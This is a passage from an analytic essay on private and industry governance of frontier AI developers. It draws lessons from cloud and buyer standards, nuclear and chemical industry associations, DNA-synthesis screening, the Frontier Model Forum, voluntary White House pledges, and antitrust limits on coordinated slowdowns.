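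Cloud computing is more promising for security norms. A developer that rents a data centre doesn't want anyone to steal its model, so it has a reason to demand strong security there. Inspectors can examine locks, access records and network equipment much as the Accord's engineers examined fire doors. A few large developers could agree on a common security standard and share the cost of inspections. Developers have far less reason to demand that a cloud provider stop other customers from misusing its computers.

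So many businesses buy access to AI models that they would usually have to act together to impose a safety standard on a developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer makes a profit of $1 billion a year from selling its model, and that some buyers demand a safety programme costing $200 million a year. The developer would lose less by refusing unless those buyers accounted for more than 20% of its profit. A group of banks or hospitals might reach that share with a developer that specialises in their industry, but probably not with one that also sells to millions of consumers.

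The developer could also satisfy demanding buyers without changing what it sells to anyone else. Rausch and colleagues warn that soy traders might do this by selling certified beans to some customers and the rest to less demanding ones. Keeping the beans separate is expensive, but adding extra filters to a model for a bank costs a developer little. A norm about how the developer trains or tests the underlying model is harder to apply to only some customers, because they all use that model. Such norms would spread further if buyers could enforce them, but buyers can see much less of that work.

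In Tsoy's model, each travel agency left the others to pay for extra safety. A binding agreement could make them all contribute, much as the Accord made brands contribute to inspections. This might help, but only to prevent harms that cost the agencies money.

Governments come closest to meeting all five conditions. An agency can spend a great deal, include a right of inspection in the contract and enforce it in court. It can also pay for safety work that benefits people who are not its customers. However, government purchasing is not purely private governance. A government may also want the opposite of a safety norm, as Israel did if the leaked Project Nimbus documents are accurate. In most countries, government orders may also be too small a share of a frontier developer's sales for the threat of losing them to matter much.

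Even a powerful buyer would struggle to check whether a model complies with its standards. A satellite can photograph a cleared field, and an engineer can check whether a factory has repaired a column. A buyer that tests a model sees how it responded, but not what the developer did to make it safe. The developer may also replace the model a few months later, so an inspection goes out of date much sooner than a building survey. Buyers could require notice and a new assessment for every major change, but this would bring back the access problems that Apollo and METR have faced.

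The soy ban's permanent penalty would be hard to copy for AI too. A field cleared in 2009 was still ineligible 15 years later, but few customers will want an AI model that old. To deter a developer, buyers would also have to refuse its next model, which may be the one they most want.

The Accord also gave enforcement rights to unions, which represented the people most likely to die in an unsafe factory. A buyers' agreement on AI could give similar rights to an outside organisation, but it is unclear which organisation could represent the likely victims. Garment workers share an employer and can join a union before an accident, whereas people who will be defrauded with the help of a model cannot organise beforehand because they do not know that they will be victims.

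## Industry associations that police their members

A firm's competitors can also have reason to police it. Customers, investors and officials often cannot tell the companies in an industry apart, so an accident at one can damage the reputation of all. Some industries have responded by founding associations that write safety rules for their members. A few also inspect members and press the worst ones to improve.

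### Why rivals share a reputation

Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, models how a group's reputation affects its members. Outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they also judge the member by the group's past behavior. A careful company in an industry with a bad record therefore gets only part of the credit for its care.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a shared reputation leads to both policing and free riding. Suppose an industry has ten equal firms, and outsiders judge each firm 30% on its own safety record and 70% on the industry's average. If one firm improves its record by 10 points, its reputation rises by 3 points directly and by 0.7 through the average. Each of its nine rivals also gains 0.7 points. If a point of reputation is worth $10 million to each firm, the firm that improved gains $37 million and its rivals together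 gain $63 million.

If the improvement costs $50 million, a firm that pays for it loses $13 million overall, whatever the others do. Yet if all ten paid, each would gain $100 million. So each firm wants its rivals to pay but would rather not pay itself. An association could solve the problem by making any firm that skips the improvement lose more than $13 million. In an industry of only three firms, each would gain $53 million from its own improvement and would pay for it without pressure from an association.

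Share prices suggest that one company's failures can hurt its rivals. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* cites research in which one company's drug recall lowered the combined value of 50 rivals by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company issuing the recall, even though it might have expected to win some of that company's customers.

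Barnett and King also studied the chemical industry, where a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people in December 1984. They collected 92 other accidents from 1980 to 2000 and tracked the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations for five days after each one. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value. In the five years after Bhopal, it cost them about 1.1%, almost as much as the roughly 1.4% that the firm that had the accident lost on average over the whole period.

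### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Its first chairman said the accident had made them realise that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

INPO puts pressure on its members in several steps:

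1. A team that includes staff from other operators inspects the plant.
2. If the team finds a serious gap, INPO records it and its causes as an "area for improvement" and works with the plant to close it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).
3. INPO gives the plant a numerical grade, which it keeps confidential.
4. Once a year, the operators' chief executives meet in a closed session and see a ranking of their plants from best to worst, as Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes.
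5. A plant's grade affects what its owner pays for insurance.

James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists confidential grades, industry pressure and insurance rates among the reasons the system works. Confidentiality gives plant staff less reason to hide problems from inspectors, but it also prevents customers and investors from reacting to a bad grade. The grade instead affects the chief executive's reputation among peers, who understand it and know that a serious accident at the plant would hurt them too. Jim von Suskil, an executive at the power company NRG Energy, told Claims Journal (2010) that chief executives are "really challenged by their peers" over results and decisions.

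Operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. American nuclear operators own the mutual that insures their plants, so a badly run plant threatens the others' funds as well as their reputation. Devanney, who writes a blog critical of nuclear regulation, claims that an operator outside INPO could hardly get insurance at all. He also points out that nuclear liability law makes operators help pay for one another's accidents. If he is right, INPO membership is voluntary in name only, and the "hostage" remark partly describes the operators' finances.

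Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes what happened when an operator resisted this pressure. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the underlying problems. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then found the company's recovery plan inadequate, and in January 1988 its president sent the company a harsh letter that blamed senior management. The company's chairman and president soon left, and the plant restarted in 1989.

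Years of private criticism had failed at Peach Bottom before the regulator acted. INPO then judged that the company's executives were at fault, which made it hard for the company to blame a few operators who slept on duty. The regulator could close the plant, but INPO's judgement of the executives carried particular weight because it came from people who ran the same kind of plant.

INPO can also involve the regulator. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. Plants therefore have more reason to heed INPO's warnings than its own powers alone would give them.

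Rees considers INPO a striking success, and American plants did become much safer and more reliable after 1979. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and all the operators joined INPO at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The case that INPO works rests mainly on detailed accounts of how it changed particular plants. These accounts are persuasive about how INPO works but can't measure the size of its effect.

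The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also had advantages that few industries share. According to King and Lenox, Rees notes that it had few members and that government regulation reduced competition between them. An operator that helped another run its reactor safely was therefore unlikely to lose customers. INPO's members also faced the threat of government intervention from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet."

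### Responsible Care's record on pollution

The American chemical industry responded to Bhopal with a much gentler scheme. In 1989 its main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

The codes told companies what to manage but did not set targets. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a production process, or by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody outside had to check. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme,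 but had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's 2000 study.

King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used a federal register of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same part of the industry.

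Companies that joined Responsible Care polluted more than similar companies to begin with, and they then improved more slowly. After 1990 the rest of the industry cut its emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their old rate. Members had more easy improvements left to make, so they should have improved faster than the rest if they had been learning from one another.

The result does not prove that membership slowed companies' progress in cutting pollution. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But this test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have found it harder to cut pollution for reasons unrelated to the programme.

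*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, estimates the effect of Responsible Care in a way that accounts for companies choosing whether to join. The method relies on the fact that when a company joins, all its plants become members. For example, a chemical company might join because regulators are already forcing its New Jersey plant to clean up, which makes the programme's requirements cheap to meet there. Its Louisiana plant then becomes a member for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. Comparing plants like the Louisiana one with similar plants owned by non-members gives a better estimate of how membership affects pollution. The method assumes that the clean-up in New Jersey does not itself change pollution in Louisiana, as it might if the company installed the same new equipment in both places.

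In the final version of their study, published in 2013, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the increase offset roughly four years of reductions. The exact figure deserves some caution because in an earlier version, with a somewhat smaller sample and a measure of pollution relative to plant size, they found no difference in most tests and an increase of 7–9% in a few. They did not find in either version that the programme reduced pollution on average.

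King and Lenox suggest that members polluted more because membership reduced the pressure to spend money on cleaner production. When critics or regulators complained, a company could point to its membership in a respected programme. Free riders had particular reason to join because they could share the industry's good reputation without proving that they deserved it.

### Accidents, certification and reassurance

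The same two economists found a much more favourable result on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When the economists instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% of the same baseline. The true effect could be anywhere in this range or somewhat outside it, but both methods point to fewer accidents.

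Members' self-interest could explain the difference between pollution and accidents. An explosion can destroy a company's equipment and injure its staff, so the company has good reason to use safety advice from its peers. Explosions also make the news, and after Bhopal such news hurt the whole industry. Routine emissions do the polluter little harm and attract less attention. An association without sanctions can still help members do what is already in their interest, which probably included preventing accidents.

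Responsible Care later added the outside checks its critics had asked for. A spokesman told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that Responsible Care had replaced its codes with a new management system and introduced a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member had to obtain third-party certification.

Two studies found that certification had no detectable effect, on average, on members' emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' emissions with those of other plants before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants.

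Both studies could have missed a small effect, and the second was quite likely to miss one because serious accidents are rare. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that outside certification will fix a weak standard. A certifier can confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution, but the company may pass without polluting any less. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, look for specific problems in how a plant operates and return to check whether the operator has fixed them.

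Responsible Care did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that after 1989 an average accident at one firm no longer noticeably affected other firms' share prices. The time that had passed since the Bhopal disaster did not explain the change, which suggests that investors weren't simply forgetting it. Barnett and King think openness is the most likely explanation. Members gave thousands of plant tours, told local officials about the risks and helped one another respond quickly to accidents.

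The improvement came from accidents at member firms doing less damage to everyone else. Members were no better protected from other firms' accidents than non-members were, so a company could free ride by staying outside the programme and getting the same protection.

The programme therefore reassured investors without reducing pollution, though fewer accidents may have justified some of that reassurance. But if firms police one another because they share a bad reputation, an association that repairs the reputation first removes much of the pressure to change anything else. The example of the ten firms leaves out the possibility that they would spend their money on advertising to repair their reputation.

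### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

INPO and Responsible Care deal mostly with harm from their members' own plants. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium tries to prevent harm by its members' customers, which is closer to the misuse of AI models. Its members make DNA to order for laboratories, and a customer could try to buy genetic material from a dangerous pathogen. Since 2009 they have agreed to check the requested sequence and the customer before filling an order. The consortium says its members account for about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

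Screening DNA orders costs money and brings in no sales. Software can check a sequence cheaply, but a trained person has to review the doubtful cases, which can delay an honest customer's order. As the price of DNA falls, screening takes a larger share of what the company earns from each order. For example, a hypothetical $2 check would take a fifth of a $10 profit, but half of the profit if competition cut it to $4. A competitor outside the consortium can skip the check, charge less and deliver sooner.

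An 80% share is also less impressive here than it would be in the soy trade, because someone who wants to misuse DNA needs only one company willing to sell. Test purchases have shown that companies sometimes fill orders their screening should have stopped.

Governments have begun to make the voluntary norm mandatory. In 2024 the US government published a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. An executive order in May 2025 called for a revised version with stronger enforcement. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed screening duties as part of its planned Biotech Act. Some consortium members have supported mandatory screening, which would impose the same cost on their competitors.

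The consortium shows that competitors can maintain a costly rule against misuse for many years. A few large companies wanted to avoid the scandal of supplying an attacker, and most orders need little checking. But members have no power over companies that never joined. AI developers that refuse dangerous requests have the same problem with less careful rivals and with open-weight models.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

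Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an association for frontier developers. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the forum. These six include several of the largest American developers, but not xAI or any Chinese company.

According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, members of the Forum must publicly acknowledge AI safety risks and disclose how they evaluate and reduce them. They must review safety throughout a model's life and be able to delay or suspend a release. They must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations, and commit money and participation for at least three years. These conditions describe a reasonable safety programme, but they do not provide for the Forum to inspect, grade or expel a member, and each developer decides for itself whether its review justifies a delay.

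Much of the Frontier Model Forum's work is advice and research. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) highlights a series of technical reports on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage the most severe risks. The report also says the Forum and its partner, the AI Safety Fund, allocated more than $10 million to research. Some of this money paid for the Virology Capability Test, which evaluates models' knowledge of work with viruses. All of this can help developers that want to be careful, but a developer can belong to the Forum and ignore it.

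The Forum's most distinctive activity is sharing information. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement that covers three kinds, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* explains:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards
- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to misuse models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

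In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared such information, including collections of successful attacks on safeguards, and that it had helped them make their models safer. The Forum also used the information to write guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. This is the Forum's own account, but it is plausible, because a developer that tells its rivals about a new attack loses little and may learn about the next one from them.

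The agreement covers dangers that members have discovered, not whether members have kept their promises. A developer that released a model without running a test it had promised could share every weakness it knew of and never mention the missing test. In a May 2026 paper, the Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes voluntary sharing from formal incident reporting. When a developer voluntarily briefs a government, the two sides agree on what is useful to share. This encourages candour about common threats, but a company can leave out whatever it wants to hide.

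The table compares the Forum with the nuclear and chemical associations.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The American nuclear operators | 130 to 160 chemical producers | Six developers by May 2024 |
| Standard | Common criteria for running a plant | More than 100 management practices, without targets | Each developer's own guidelines, with shared advice |
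| Who checks compliance | Inspectors, including staff of other operators | The member itself, in a yearly report | The member itself |
| What members learn about one another | How their plants rank | Progress and problems, discussed in meetings | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities |
| Pressure on a poor performer | Other chief executives, insurance rates and the NRC | Gentle persuasion and offers of help | No formal sanction |

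The Forum's powers are closest to those of early Responsible Care. They are weaker in one respect, because the Forum does not require members to report their progress against a common list of practices with the chief executive's signature, as chemical companies had to. Like INPO, the Forum shares lessons from incidents and has few members. Its small size is an advantage because each developer affects the industry's reputation more than one chemical company among hundreds did.

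The Forum's resemblance to Responsible Care is a reason for modest expectations, though it does not imply that the Forum's members will become less safe. Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents, which its members had their own reasons to prevent. The Forum's information sharing could likewise help developers fix weaknesses that embarrass them or harm their customers. Responsible Care's results on pollution suggest that such sharing would do much less to reduce harms that fall on outsiders and are hard to trace.

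### Could it become more like INPO?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that help competitors cooperate on safety: they trust one another, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose a lot if nobody does, risk little by cooperating when a rival does not, and gain little by cheating when rivals cooperate. These conditions offer a way to judge how far AI developers could cooperate. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI at the time.

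Nuclear operators met most of these conditions. Another serious accident could have ended their business, and an operator that neglected safety did not win customers from its neighbours. A frontier developer that skips a month of testing may release its model before its rivals and keep the customers it wins. AI developers also trust each other less, as OpenAI's dispute with Musk's companies shows. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first is not always an advantage, and the incentive to cheat would be weaker if customers could easily switch to a better model later.

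An accident at one AI developer is also less likely to hurt the others. After the Hugging Face attack, a company that distrusted OpenAI could buy a model from Anthropic or Google, so a developer can gain customers from a rival's accident. But if customers begin to fear AI agents in general, or governments respond with rules for the whole industry, every developer suffers. A much larger accident would be more likely to have this effect, as Three Mile Island and Bhopal did. Both older associations began after a disaster had shown their members that one company's accident could hurt them all.

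Peer inspection would also be awkward. An engineer from one electricity company could inspect another's plant without threatening its sales, but OpenAI would be unlikely to let Google's researchers examine an unreleased model. The Forum could hire its own inspectors or use outside evaluators such as METR. It would have to pay them from a common fund and let them choose what to examine. Otherwise, members would keep the control over auditors that OpenAI has now.

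A less intrusive first step would be to check whether members run the tests they have promised. An inspector could confirm this from records and a few interviews, without learning how a model works, and then show the developers' chief executives a confidential ranking. This would address breaches that current embedded evaluations are unlikely to catch. The ranking might shame an executive who cares what the others think. If an executive does not care, the inspector would need the backing of a regulator with the power to shut the operation down, as INPO had at Peach Bottom.

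## How many unlike firms agree on one norm

American nuclear operators ran similar plants under one regulator, so a rule that suited one usually suited the rest. Firms in the AI supply chain have less in common. A rule that barely affects one firm may threaten another's main product, and a firm that would follow the rule alongside its rivals may refuse to go first. Small differences like these can determine whether every firm adopts a norm or hardly any do.

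### Why one reluctant firm matters so much

In a simple example, six developers are considering a norm, such as testing every model for a month before release. Each will keep the norm once a certain number of the others do, and that number is its threshold. A firm with a threshold of 0 keeps the norm whatever the others do, while a firm with a threshold of 5 waits until all five others keep it.

Suppose six firms have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first firm starts alone. The second sees one firm keeping the norm and joins, the third sees two and joins, and so on until all six have joined. If the second firm's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first firm still starts, but the norm spreads no further, because each of the others needs to see at least two firms keeping it and sees only one. This happens even though the other five firms are as willing as before.

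The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this effect in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a crowd of 100 people deciding whether to riot. He concluded that one cannot infer people's willingness to act from the outcome. Someone who saw only one developer testing its models might wrongly conclude that the other five did not care about safety.

The thresholds depend on costs and benefits. Suppose that keeping the norm earns the second firm $65 million a year through customers' trust and costs it $20 million in testing. The firm also loses $10 million of business to each rival that does not keep the norm. Keeping the norm then leaves it $5 million worse off if no other firm does so, but $5 million better off if one does, so its threshold is 1. If its testing cost rises to $30 million, its threshold becomes 2, and the number of firms keeping the norm falls from six to one.

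AI firms differ in all of these amounts. A developer with a large testing team pays little extra to follow a testing norm, but a month's delay could be very expensive for one short of money. A company whose name is on a consumer product gains more trust from good conduct than a supplier whose name users never see. An American and a Chinese developer answer to different governments, and neither can easily check what the other does. A firm's business model can also change what a norm means. A developer that runs its own model can promise to suspend abusive users, but one that publishes its model's parameters cannot. A chip maker has no model to test.

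In the second version of the example, the norm would survive if all six firms adopted it at once, because each would then see five others following it. The firms only lack a way to adopt it together. An agreement that took effect only once all six had signed would solve this, since a firm would risk nothing by signing early. Many treaties work this way.

A norm can also unravel. If all six firms keep the norm under the original thresholds and the firm with a threshold of 0 then abandons it, the firm that needed five others sees only four and leaves. The firm that needed four then sees three and leaves, and so on until no firm is left. If the most reluctant firm leaves instead, the other five stay, so the norm depends most on the firm that was willing to keep it alone.

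### How groups enforce norms without a state

Firms that have joined also need a reason not to cheat. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems without a government running them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred villagers from sending more cows to the common mountain pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined violators and kept half of each fine.

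Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) found that commons that lasted usually had monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and rose with repeated offences. A small first fine shows someone who broke a rule in a bad year that others noticed, without driving him out. Ostrom also observed that people followed the rules as long as most others did, so monitoring reassured honest users as well as catching cheats. AI suppliers could also use graduated penalties. For example, a cloud company that hesitates to cut off a large customer might be willing to delay that customer's access to new processors.

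The villagers Ostrom studied could see one another's cows and expected their children to inherit the pasture. The largest groups she studied had about 15,000 people, all in one country. One of her conditions for success was that governments did not challenge the users' right to make their own rules, a right that competing companies do not always have.

When the parties change partners often, the victim of a breach may be unable to punish it alone. Suppose a trader earns 1 a year from each of 20 partners and could gain an extra 15, once, by cheating one of them. At the discount weight of 0.9 used earlier for the loss of customers, each partner's future business is worth 9 today. The trader will cheat if only the victim would stop dealing with him, but he will stay honest if the victim can persuade one other partner to stop as well, because he would then lose 18.

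*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) models how much information this requires. In one version of the model, people know only what has happened to them. A victim cheats the next partner, who cheats the next, and the fear of starting this chain keeps everyone honest. But this works only if people are very patient, especially in large groups, and a single mistake can destroy all cooperation. In another version, each person carries a label showing whether they have recently cheated. Partners punish a labelled cheat for a fixed time and then forgive them. Cooperation is much easier to sustain this way because people need to know only a partner's label, not their whole history. A reliable public record of which developers had broken their promises could serve as such a label.

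### The Maghribi traders

A famous historical example of this kind of enforcement comes from Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Cairo might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could lie about the price he sold them for. Avner Greif, an economic historian, argued from the merchants' surviving letters that they formed a coalition. They wrote to one another about agents' conduct, and all of them refused to employ an agent who had cheated any member until he paid compensation. When word spread that an agent in Jerusalem had embezzled a trader's money, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him.

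Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged this account in *The Economic History Review* in 2012. They argued that the traders also took disputes to court and did business with people outside the supposed coalition, and that Greif's own examples did not show collective punishment. Greif replied in the same journal that many of the legal cases they cited did not concern long-distance trade. By his count of the documents, courts played only a minor part in controlling agents.

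The traders clearly exchanged a lot of information about one another, but scholars dispute whether this was enough without courts to enforce agreements. The modern cases in which private pressure worked look more like Edwards and Ogilvie's account, since the soy ban depended on state records and the audits in Gujarat depended on the regulator's penalties.

Even if Greif is right, AI firms would find it hard to imitate the merchants he studied. Those merchants did similar work, and one who hired an agent might be somebody else's agent on the next voyage, so each needed a good reputation with the others. OpenAI does not need Google's business in this way. It depends more on Microsoft, which has its own reasons not to punish it.

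### What became of the 2023 pledges

The first large test of a shared pledge in AI began in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in 2024. Their promises included testing models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights (the learned parameters a thief would need to copy a model).

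In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 76% of the items, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The results varied enormously from one promise to another.

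| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share information with government | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them. Companies scored lowest on their commitment to secure model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven scored zero. The paper's results section gives this average as 22.9%, which cannot be right because the other five companies scored at most 66.7% each, so the average could not exceed 21%.

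A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reason not to publish how it protects its model. But three companies scored 66.7% on weight security, so some disclosure is evidently possible. The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything, because the researchers did not measure what the companies did before signing.

Some of the poor results come from asking different kinds of companies to promise the same thing. The eleven companies that scored zero included Nvidia, Palantir and Scale AI, whose main business is not developing models. The average score for labelling AI-generated images and sound was high, at 92%, partly because companies that made no models for generating them passed automatically. The average was 84% among the eight companies that did make such models. Wang and colleagues recommend writing separate commitments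 for each layer of the supply chain.

The text had to change to fit new members. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company behind the frontier could have signed it without its next model being covered. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best model.

The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. The early group had slightly longer to publish its evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the early signatories' businesses better. The thresholds in the example would produce the same pattern, because the firms that find the norm easiest to follow would join first. Average compliance can fall as a pledge gains signatories.

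### Promises that depend on rivals

A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic had thus replaced an unconditional commitment with a conditional one. There is a reasonable case for this, because a developer that stops alone may only lose its customers to a less careful rival. A conditional promise that the developer would keep is also more useful than an absolute one that it would abandon under pressure.

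Anthropic's condition, that it will pause if it is well ahead, is a poor basis for a shared norm. A promise to pause if rivals do gives them a reason to pause, but this condition does not. Only one developer can be well ahead of all the others, so if they all adopted the clause, at most one would ever pause. That developer would also give up the least. Askell and colleagues cite research on continuing technology races which suggests that a leader has less incentive to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the condition had been met, because they cannot see developers' unreleased models.

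Seven months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers slow down together. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, sets out three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies, and cooperation between countries. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, stresses that he wants to slow development rather than halt it. His two main reasons were that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown that existing safeguards were inadequate.

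Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). In July, senior employees of several developers had already signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. In the example's terms, they were saying that their employers had high thresholds.

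Public agreement of this kind requires very little of a company. Nobody had said how much slower development should be, how long the slowdown should last or how one company would know that another had complied. OpenAI was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but those talks appeared to concern safety work rather than a general slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

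Firms outside the leading group saw the proposal differently. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called it the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape regulation. China Daily, a state newspaper, likened it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the essay said openly that Amodei wanted to widen America's lead over China. A Chinese developer would probably not accept a slowdown designed to keep it behind.

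### What competition law lets rivals agree on

An agreement that binds every firm at once is the obvious solution to the threshold problem, but competitors who make one may violate antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price-fixing, and judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

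A good motive does not by itself make an agreement among competitors legal. An association of American engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A court might also reject a developer's safety defense of a joint slowdown.

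Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains which kinds of cooperation come closest to violating antitrust law. The nearest precedent is a 2014 policy statement in which the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that well-designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

| Subject of cooperation between developers | Risk under American competition law |
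|---|---|
| Attacks on safeguards, signs of misuse, defensive techniques | Low, if they leave out prices, customers and business plans |
| Joint safety testing | Usually manageable, if the cooperation is no broader than safety requires |
| Common technical standards | Depends on whether they shut out other companies |
| Release dates, investment in training, pace of development | High, because these are things on which developers compete |

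A developer can slow down on its own, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, but developers who agree to slow down together run a legal risk. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. They may have had different conversations in mind, since sharing news of an attack needs much less legal protection than setting a common pace.

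American officials responded coolly to the idea of an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption set off "all of my alarm bells", and he suspected them of trying to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open to discussion. He said in September that the government was considering whether to update the 2014 statement for AI, but that no frontier developer had asked to see him, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

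Companies had little current guidance on cooperating with competitors. The authorities withdrew their general guidelines on the subject in December 2024. They asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to aicentral in *The “Safety” Cartel*. The Justice Department published guidance on 3 December 2026, but Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, describes it as explaining how companies should handle their own use of AI under existing law, which is a different subject.

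A group of developers could instead describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department answers such requests in business review letters, a service it relaunched in July 2026. Four weeks later, it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter would be useful to the developers, but the department could later withdraw it.

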